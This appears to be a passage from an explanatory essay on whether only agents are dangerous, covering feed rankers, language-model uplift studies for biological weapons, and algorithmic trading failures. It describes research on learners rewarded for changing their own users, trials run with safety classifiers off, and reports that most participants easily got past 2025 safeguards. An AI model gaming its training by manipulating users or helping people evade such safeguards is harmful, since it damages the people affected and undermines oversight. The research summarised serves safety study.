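A single ranking call takes a user's history and a set of posts, returns an ordered list, and stops until the next request, much like the payroll program. It doesn't act over time, so it fails the Franklin-Graesser definition. On the strict reading, it meets none of the weak notion's four criteria, or perhaps one for running unattended. It meets all four on the lenient reading, for the same poor reasons as payroll software. X's code stores a user's scored posts for three minutes and can reuse them if the user refreshes the feed, but that is the program's own memory, like the payroll program's file of running totals.

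The whole system, however, including its logs and training, operates for years on a platform full of people, senses what they do, and acts by choosing what they see. The weighted sum gives it a built-in goal. It also affects what it later senses, because people respond mostly to posts it shows them. This would be true even if X stopped training the model, because the model's input includes a user's recent actions.

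X's recommender system as a whole arguably meets the Franklin-Graesser definition of an agent. It is unclear whether that system includes the engineers, who choose its weights and keep changing them. If it does, the agent is closer to a company than a program. But the definition allows designers to supply the goal, so the software can qualify without its engineers.

On the strict reading of the weak notion of agency, the system has autonomy and reactivity but no social ability in the ordinary sense. It arguably has some pro-activeness, because X's code can lift a little-seen post by an author with few followers to about fifteenth place in a feed, which gives the post a chance to attract responses. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs similarly tried new prices unprompted.

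A ranker is a debatable counterexample to the claim that only agents are dangerous. Someone defending the claim can accept that the ranking call is not an agent but argue that the harm comes from the whole system, which is an agent. This reply is reasonable if the harm depends on the system learning from people it has already influenced.

### Training that rewards changing the user

A recommender that predicts clicks can improve either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, for instance by driving away people with unusual tastes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a training method rewards the second approach. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for any change that an algorithm causes in its own future input.

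They don't regard all such changes as bad. For example, a collision warning system serves its purpose by preventing some of the crashes it predicts. They also distinguish an incentive that exists from one that a learner would act on. An incentive is hidden if the learner would not learn to exploit it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

In one simple test, a program predicts two random numbers each round. Both numbers average zero, and the program's penalty is its squared error. The intended answer is to predict zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round.

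Suppose each number normally has a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises its average error from 1 to about 1.25, but the first number's error is zero from the next round on, so the total falls to about 1.25.

Ordinary training almost never found it, because such training adjusts the program to reduce the error in the current round, and the higher prediction only increases that error.

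Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A program that happens to predict above 0.5 gets easier numbers, so it does well and the method copies it. With large populations, the programs often learned to predict above 0.5, although the penalty had not changed. Copying more frequently made this more likely.

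Another test used Q-learning, the method in Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiment, without a population. The program played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting scored half a point more in the current round, but cooperating added a full point to the next round's reward. Krueger and colleagues gave future rewards no weight, so the program should always have defected, but in three of five runs it cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperating, which scored 0, with defecting after defecting, which scored −1/2.

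Finally, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site. Each article the recommender put at the top raised the reader's interest in its topic, and readers came back more often when the topic interested them more. Recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner, and their readers' interests changed faster and further. Once accuracy passed about 60 percent, these recommenders also changed readers' interests more than equally accurate ones with ordinary training. The researchers tried rotating programs among separate environments so that no program would benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

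Krueger and colleagues programmed the simulated readers to change. Their experiment shows that a company could unintentionally start rewarding its recommender for changing people, even while its stated goal stays the same, but not that any company has done so. Still, a company that runs two rankers for a month and keeps the one with more engagement is selecting in much the same way as population-based training, and it might keep the ranker that made people easier to please.

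The Franklin-Graesser definition doesn't distinguish a recommender that gains by changing its users from one that doesn't, or from the collision warning, because all three affect their later input.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence on how a real feed affects political opinion comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic For You feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Working independently of X, Gauthier and colleagues recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, asked which feed they had been using, and randomly assigned each to one of the two. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 finished the study.

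The study was in effect two experiments. About half of the people who began on the chronological feed had to switch the algorithm on, and about half of those who began on the algorithmic feed had to switch it off. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
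| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. The issues in the top row include inflation, immigration and crime. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

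Gauthier and colleagues also compared the posts in the two feeds, using a browser extension that some participants installed. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts rose from 32.0 to 33.0 percent. The algorithm cut the share of posts from news organizations from 26.7 to 11.3 percent and raised the share from political activists from 21.5 to 27.3 percent.

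Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect, probably because people had followed new accounts while using it. Those who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists, and the chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched it off kept following the accounts they had already found, so the chronological feed of someone who has used the algorithm for years still reflects much of its influence.

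The estimate of the 4.7-point effect is imprecise. Only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7. The data on followed accounts cover fewer than half of those 1,200. People had also chosen their original feeds, so those who sought out the chronological one may differ from the rest in unmeasured ways. The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off did remain after adjusting for age, education and other measured traits. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

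### Null results from Meta

Earlier and larger experiments had found no political effects. During the 2020 election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics who had the final say over the analysis. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, switched users of both platforms to chronological feeds for three months. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their attitudes did not measurably change. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but showed 23,377 Facebook users less content from sources that shared their politics, reducing it from about 54 percent of their feed to 36 percent. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed.

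*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) mentions Bagchi and colleagues' criticism of this work. Facebook had taken temporary measures around the election, which may explain why its normal feed contained less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed. If so, the study compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that was showing less of this content than usual.

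The null results fit Gauthier and colleagues' findings better than they first appear to. Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm for people who already used it, and doing so didn't change opinions on X either. Opinions on X did change when the algorithm was switched on for people who had avoided it, but Meta's studies didn't include a comparable experiment.

What researchers change also matters. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly. (*Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.) The researchers recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign and gave them a browser extension that rearranged the For You feed as it loaded. A language model checked each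 political post for eight things, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

For a week, the extension pushed flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate either change with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. Both estimates are imprecise, and the interval for the 2.1-degree change runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

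This result weakens the reply that only a system that learns from the people it influences causes the harm. The extension's rule for moving posts ignored how the user had reacted to earlier ones. That made the extension closer to a payroll program than to an agent, yet it still changed how people felt about their opponents. X's own algorithm, which was learning, supplied the posts, so the study did not completely separate the extension from a learning system, but the control groups had that algorithm too.

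*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test of alternative feed rankings so far, with 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension applied one of five rankings to their feeds or left them unchanged. One moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and another added news from 95 credible sources.

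Together the five rankings lowered affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree drop in the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly.

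Nyhan and colleagues' experiment could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so it could not have detected a change of 0.03. The null results from Meta show that those particular changes did not have large effects over those months, which doesn't contradict the later findings.

Adopting one of these gentler rankings would not change a platform's score on the agent criteria, just as making MCAS safer would not have changed its score.

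### The Los Angeles verdict

People worry about how feeds affect mental health as well as political opinion. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, had settled before the trial.

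The verdict was about design, not specifically about ranking. Section 230, an American law, shields companies from liability for what other people post. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), Kaley's lawyers tried to get around the law by focusing on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which loads posts endlessly.

Neither feature is a ranking algorithm or anything like an agent. A page can be endless even when its posts are in chronological order. Something still has to choose the next post or video, and a good ranker presumably makes it harder to stop. The verdict doesn't establish how much of the harm came from ranking, but if the jury was right, some of it came from very simple software.

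Meta replied that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube argued during the trial that it isn't a social media platform. The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported, and denied a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that YouTube did the same less than a week later. Both appeals appeared to still be pending in early December.

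The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) reports that by September Meta, under pressure from nearly all the state attorneys general, had agreed to new features and settings for teenagers.

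A jury's finding about one woman can't show how common such harm is. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending and may produce more evidence, but people who sue are not a random sample of users.

### Small effects on a great many people

The measured effects of feeds are small or mixed, which gives some reason to doubt that feeds are dangerous. A shift of two degrees on a scale of 100 is not much. A change of opinion is also not necessarily harmful, since there is nothing wrong with worrying more about inflation. None of these experiments showed that a feed made people more violent or changed which party they supported.

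The usual reply is that small effects add up across many users. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020. If its feed seriously harmed one in a thousand, that would be 231,000 people, but Nyhan and colleagues' experiment would have included only about 23 of them, far too few to shift an average. Experiments that measure average effects are a poor way to look for rare, severe harm of the kind Kaley described.

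The obvious weakness of this reply is its invented rate of one in a thousand. Multiplying by 231 million can make even a wrong rate look alarming, and if the true rate is zero, the true total is zero too. Scale is a reason to look harder for the harm, but it isn't evidence that the harm exists.

Stray and colleagues offer a better reason to think that experiments understate the effects of ranking changes. An experiment changes the feeds of only a few thousand people, so their friends keep posting the same things and people who post for a living have no reason to adapt. If X changed the ranking for everyone, professional posters would learn which posts the new ranking promotes and produce more of them. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefits of a gentler ranking. By the same logic, it would also increase the damage from a worse one, though nobody has measured either effect.

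The danger of misuse is easier to support with existing evidence. Piccardi and colleagues made people colder towards the other party by adding about eleven posts a day to their feeds, and three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience. A platform's owner could do the same to every user by changing the ranking code. The effect on each person would probably be small, but it could matter in a close election, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it. A large feed ranker is therefore dangerous in the sense used here, because it could seriously harm an institution. This conclusion is much less certain than it is for MCAS.

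## Models that give hazardous help in a single answer

A language model that answers one question and stops can contribute to serious harm just by producing text, as when its answer helps somebody make a weapon. Someone who believes that only agents are dangerous can blame the harm from a social media feed on the larger system that learns from its users, but that reply is less convincing for a model that gives a single answer.

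### Text in, text out

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A single call to a model works like this:

1. A person or another program sends the model some text, the prompt.
2. The model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next.
3. The software around the model picks a token, usually a likely one, and adds it to the end of the text.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.
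5. The software returns the answer, and the model does nothing more until the next call.

A call to a model leaves it unchanged, so a second call begins with no record of the first. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because its software sends the earlier messages again with each new one. Many products also let a model search the web, run code or work on files for hours, but none of that is part of a single call.

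Like Franklin and Graesser's payroll program, the model runs when called and then stops, and its output doesn't affect what it senses later. Each token it writes does become part of the text from which it predicts the next, but that text is the program's own working memory, like the payroll program's running totals. The model changes nothing outside the computer while it writes.

On the strict reading, a model answering a single call meets perhaps one of the weak notion's four criteria, social ability, because it reads and writes ordinary language. It doesn't monitor anything, and it runs only when somebody sends it a prompt. The lenient reading adds autonomy, because nobody directs the model while it writes, and reactivity, because it responds to the prompt. Even then, pro-activeness is hard to justify. The model may offer a suggestion that nobody asked for, but it can't start a call. Pro-activeness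 fits the payroll program better, because that program starts itself on the last day of the month.

A defender could again argue that the larger system learns, since developers can train later models on users' conversations. But an offline copy of a model on a laptop doesn't learn from anyone and could still give a hazardous answer.

The answer causes harm only if the person who reads it acts on it. That person has the goal, obtains the materials and does the work. One can count the person and the model together as an agent, but the model alone is still a program that answers and stops.

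### A drug-discovery program run in reverse

An earlier example of hazardous output came from a program that designed molecules instead of writing text. In 2022, researchers took a drug-design program that normally penalized molecules likely to be toxic and changed its scoring to reward them instead. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), this method can generate 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours.

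Somebody would still have to make one of the listed molecules and use it as a weapon. But the researchers turned a useful tool into a hazardous one without making it more autonomous or giving it any new way to act. The agent criteria can't distinguish the two versions, because a designer's goal counts equally whether it is to avoid toxicity or to seek it.

### Uplift

How dangerous a model's answers are depends on how much they add to what a person could have found anyway. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led by researchers at Amazon, call this addition uplift. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They define it as the increase in a non-expert's ability that comes from the model, compared with public tools alone. One simple way to measure it is as a ratio:

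uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

Suppose 10 of 100 people complete a task using only the internet, and 15 of another 100 complete it using the internet and a model. The uplift is 15% ÷ 10%, or 1.5. A value of 1 means the model made no difference, and a value below 1 means people did worse with it.

The comparison with public tools addresses the objection that a model shouldn't be called dangerous for hazardous knowledge that is also in textbooks. People in both groups can read the textbooks, so a model that merely repeats them should have an uplift of about 1, unless it saves people a lot of searching.

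The uplift ratio can mislead when success is rare. Tripling a success rate of 1 in 10,000 gives the same ratio as raising a rate from 20 to 60 percent, but it adds only 2 successes per 10,000 attempts, compared with 4,000. Whether the smaller increase matters depends on how many people try and how much damage one success would do.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, models were beating specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether such a model could help a beginner do laboratory work.

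The research organisation Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025, in a trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks.

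Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out what to do and which materials to request. They could try each task as often as they liked. The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

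| | With models | Internet only | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

In the first row, only nine people finished, four with models and five without. If two more people in the model group had finished, the uplift would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models greatly reducing people's chances of finishing or more than doubling them.

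Only the last row shows a statistically significant difference. That row is somewhat weaker evidence than the others because it leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions, and the people who remained in one group may have differed from those who remained in the other.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. Far fewer people finished, so the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

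They responded by fitting a statistical model to all five tasks at once, allowing for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and about an 86 percent chance of any positive effect. The interval includes 1, so the AI models may not have helped. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for some caution.

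Other results also suggested a modest benefit. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group got that far. People with models also completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

An uplift of 1.42 would be well below the level that most worried the forecasters surveyed in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as high if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The upper end of the original trial's interval is well below fivefold, at least for beginners using models from mid-2025.

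### About 200 questions and no laboratory

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. The study, by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used tasks that required only a computer. Ten people without a science background answered about 200 difficult questions in total, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, mostly did one longer task each, with or without models. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

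People with models did better than people with only the internet on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On a test of virology troubleshooting, people with models scored 27.7 percent and those with only the internet scored 5.1 percent. Experts who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models scored 22.2 percent. On a test about working with human pathogens, the scores were 41.3 percent with models, 10.4 percent without, and 31.0 percent for experts.

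Overall, Zhang and colleagues reported that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also reported that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, or to about 3.4 times the original rate. The two figures are consistent if 4.16 is an odds ratio, as the label on its interval indicates. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 5 percent means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to a success rate of 18 percent. The effect is large by either measure, but 3.4 is fairer to compare with Active Site's 1.42.

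The exception was a long virology task on which people scored 53.4 percent with models and 58.2 percent without. Everyone had received the most relevant paper in advance, which Zhang and colleagues think removed the models' main advantage, finding and explaining that material. They also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, so it is an imperfect test. Still, the result fits the idea that uplift depends heavily on what people already have.

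Models working alone often did better than people using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 percent, novices with models scored 25.3 percent, and experts scored 32.5 percent. On LAB-Bench, another biology test, models alone scored 60.5 percent and novices with models scored 42.2 percent. Many people would apparently have scored higher by copying a model's answer. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many fields, the assisted novices beat the best model, by 27.8 percent to 21.1 percent.

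The study was small, and usually only two people answered each short question. Participants also knew whether they had access to models, which could have affected how hard they tried.

### Why one effect was so much larger

The simplest explanation for the difference is that a written test requires only an answer, while someone in a laboratory still has to act on it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, likewise takes the difference to suggest that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

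People in the laboratory trial also had to know what to ask. Zhang and colleagues gave participants precise questions written by experts, which anyone could pass on to a model. The beginners in Active Site's laboratory had to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the reply made sense. Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use of models nor uploading more images predicted success at the cell-growing task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching somebody handle equipment is easier than reading about it.

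Many people took the laboratory result to mean that the main barrier was tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained by doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, dispute part of this interpretation. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations and looked at one task. It began with choosing materials and a method, a step participants could do entirely on a computer.

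By the new count, only 29 people in the model group used materials and a method that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested several materials, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people completed the task. If all 12 were among the 29, 41 percent of the people with a workable approach succeeded at the hands-on work, rather than the 21 percent suggested by the original count.

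The models had often given bad advice, so some failures that looked like clumsiness probably began with a wrong answer. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that people who chose wrongly might have failed at the hands-on work anyway. The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest. But the finding still matters for newer models, because developers can correct bad advice more easily than they can improve beginners' manual skills.

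Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue in a separate essay, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on lab inexperience to prevent misuse. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the people without models grew cells to the required standard, a task its designers had expected beginners to find difficult.

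### Nobody has measured one answer

Neither study isolates the effect of a single answer. People in Active Site's model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over 39 sessions. Zhang and colleagues' participants could question several models for hours and compare their replies.

A long conversation is also more agent-like than a single call. The user tries something, reports the result, and asks a new question, so the model's output affects its later input through the user. The model still takes no initiative, but it comes closer to acting over time and influencing what it later senses. A defender of the necessity claim could argue that most of the uplift comes from this exchange.

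The closest evidence about single answers comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests of models working alone. On the multiple-choice tests with short questions, the researchers gave each model the question without examples or follow-up and scored its reply. These replies often beat those of people who had used models for up to an hour and a half, so a single answer can evidently contain expert-level help. But the scores measure only the quality of an answer, not what a person can do with it.

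Gupta and colleagues asked people with a little relevant education to write plans for simulated attacks. Some used a model from the start, some worked without one, and some planned without one and then revised with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. Plans written with the model sometimes earned expert-level ratings for their instructions in all four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. However, the researchers confirmed material uplift, a statistically significant improvement large enough to matter, only for radiological weapons.

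Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would give one group a single answer from a model, another group unlimited conversation with it, and a third only the internet. A single answer would probably help less than unlimited conversation in laboratory work, where new problems keep coming up. The difference is less clear on written questions. People with unlimited access could stop after the first answer, but longer conversations gave them more chances to talk themselves out of a good one.

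### Results from newer models

Early trials mostly found that models gave little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 produced at most a mild and statistically insignificant improvement over using the internet alone. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with and without models from the summer of 2023.

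Models have improved greatly since then, and even Active Site's trial used models that are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope better with badly written prompts. They expect that future trials could find more uplift, which is reasonable, but participants with better advice would still have to overcome the same practical difficulties for the completion rate to rise.

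Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the newest trial, a small one in which 20 beginners wrote plans with help from either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. There was no statistically significant difference between the models. Reflection concluded that neither gives beginners material help with biological weapons. The comparison supports this only weakly, because the two models could be equally helpful and one unusual participant had a large effect on the averages. Reflection is also in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

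People with university training in biology may be a greater concern than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases of scientists using Anthropic's Claude models for risky biological research. Anthropic, which disclosed the cases in September, blocked the conversations. The cases show that trained people seek this kind of help, but not how useful the help was.

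Anthropic's assessments of its newest models are more worrying than the published trials. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5, a 2026 model, could give a malicious user "significant uplift", including capabilities they could not find elsewhere. It also judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These are a company's judgements of its own products, based on various tests, and they don't measure what attackers have done. But a developer has little obvious reason to invent a danger that obliges it to restrict its own model.

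### Rules about help, not agency

Developers' safety rules cover this kind of help whether or not the model acts as an agent. Gupta and colleagues compared the published frameworks of several large developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and found that the developers largely assess whether a model gives non-experts expert-level instruction, whether that instruction makes a material difference, and whether it would let them reliably produce and use a weapon. A model can meet all of these conditions by answering questions.

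Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The card assesses the risks from models acting autonomously separately.

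The company also tests single harmful requests separately from long conversations and tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations. These tests measure whether a model provides help it shouldn't, but not how useful that help would be.

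Developers sometimes apply such rules before they have proof of uplift. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections against helping with weapons, explicitly as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give such help to people with basic scientific training. Precaution makes sense when the harm could be very large, since waiting for a statistically significant result could mean acting only after an attack.

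Safeguards must catch a hazardous answer before the user reads it, because the model takes no later actions that could be interrupted. The safeguards of 2025 did this poorly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90 percent of the people using models showed no sign of having had trouble getting past the safeguards. Developers have since strengthened them, but stricter filters also block more legitimate research, because someone developing a vaccine may ask the same question.

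According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The two score the same on the agent criteria when answering a single question, but a malicious user could get more dangerous help from Mythos.

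A model that can give such help is dangerous in the sense used here if people can realistically use it without effective safeguards. The strongest case concerns the newest models, but the evidence for it is mostly their developer's judgement. The best laboratory trial tested older models and found no clear effect. A single call to a model is a much clearer example of a non-agent than a feed ranker is, but no experiment has yet shown how much danger one answer adds.

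## Automated trading systems

An automated trading program places its own orders, often thousands a minute, and each trade commits its owner's money. In two well-documented American failures, programs that followed simple fixed rules did damage within minutes.

### Knight's eighth server

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of old code on one of its servers. The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

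The failure was in Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's order, the parent, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares, and the router sends out child orders for 100 at a time. It has to keep count of the shares it has bought so that it can stop at 1,000. Knight's router lost that count in stages:

1. Until 2003 Knight used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left it on the servers.
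2. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier place in the router's code. Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was complete, but nobody retested it.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it used the same flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that had once switched Power Peg on.
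4. In the last days of July Knight installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.
5. On 1 August orders with the flag arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly, and the eighth ran Power Peg.

The eighth server sent child orders continuously for each parent order it received, however many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete, but it had no link to pass this on to the router.

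Only 212 customer orders went through the old code, but in about 45 minutes the router turned them into millions of child orders. These led to more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

Knight's loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute ($460 million ÷ 45 minutes), though the final total also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares.

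Knight had a chance to catch the mistake before trading opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the trouble started, the technology team tried to fix the router while it was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

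In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

### A program that sold 9 percent of the volume

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares dropped by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of it in the next fifteen. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 within about four minutes.

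The SEC investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of their report. The main event in the summary is a sale by a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed. The company owned many shares and wanted protection against a fall in the market, which was already down that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. it started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

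The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The same company had made a sale of this size within the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that also accounted for price and time. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts that time, but completed the 6 May sale in about 20 minutes.

A rule based on volume is meant to keep a large seller from swamping the market, because heavy trading usually means many buyers. But volume also rises when other programs trade the same contracts among themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everybody else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and that whoever buys a contract from the program either keeps it or is a fast-trading program, in which case such programs resell it five more times within the minute.

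| Minute | Program sells, if buyers keep the contracts | Program sells, if each contract is resold five times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 |
| Eventually | 989 | 1,957 |

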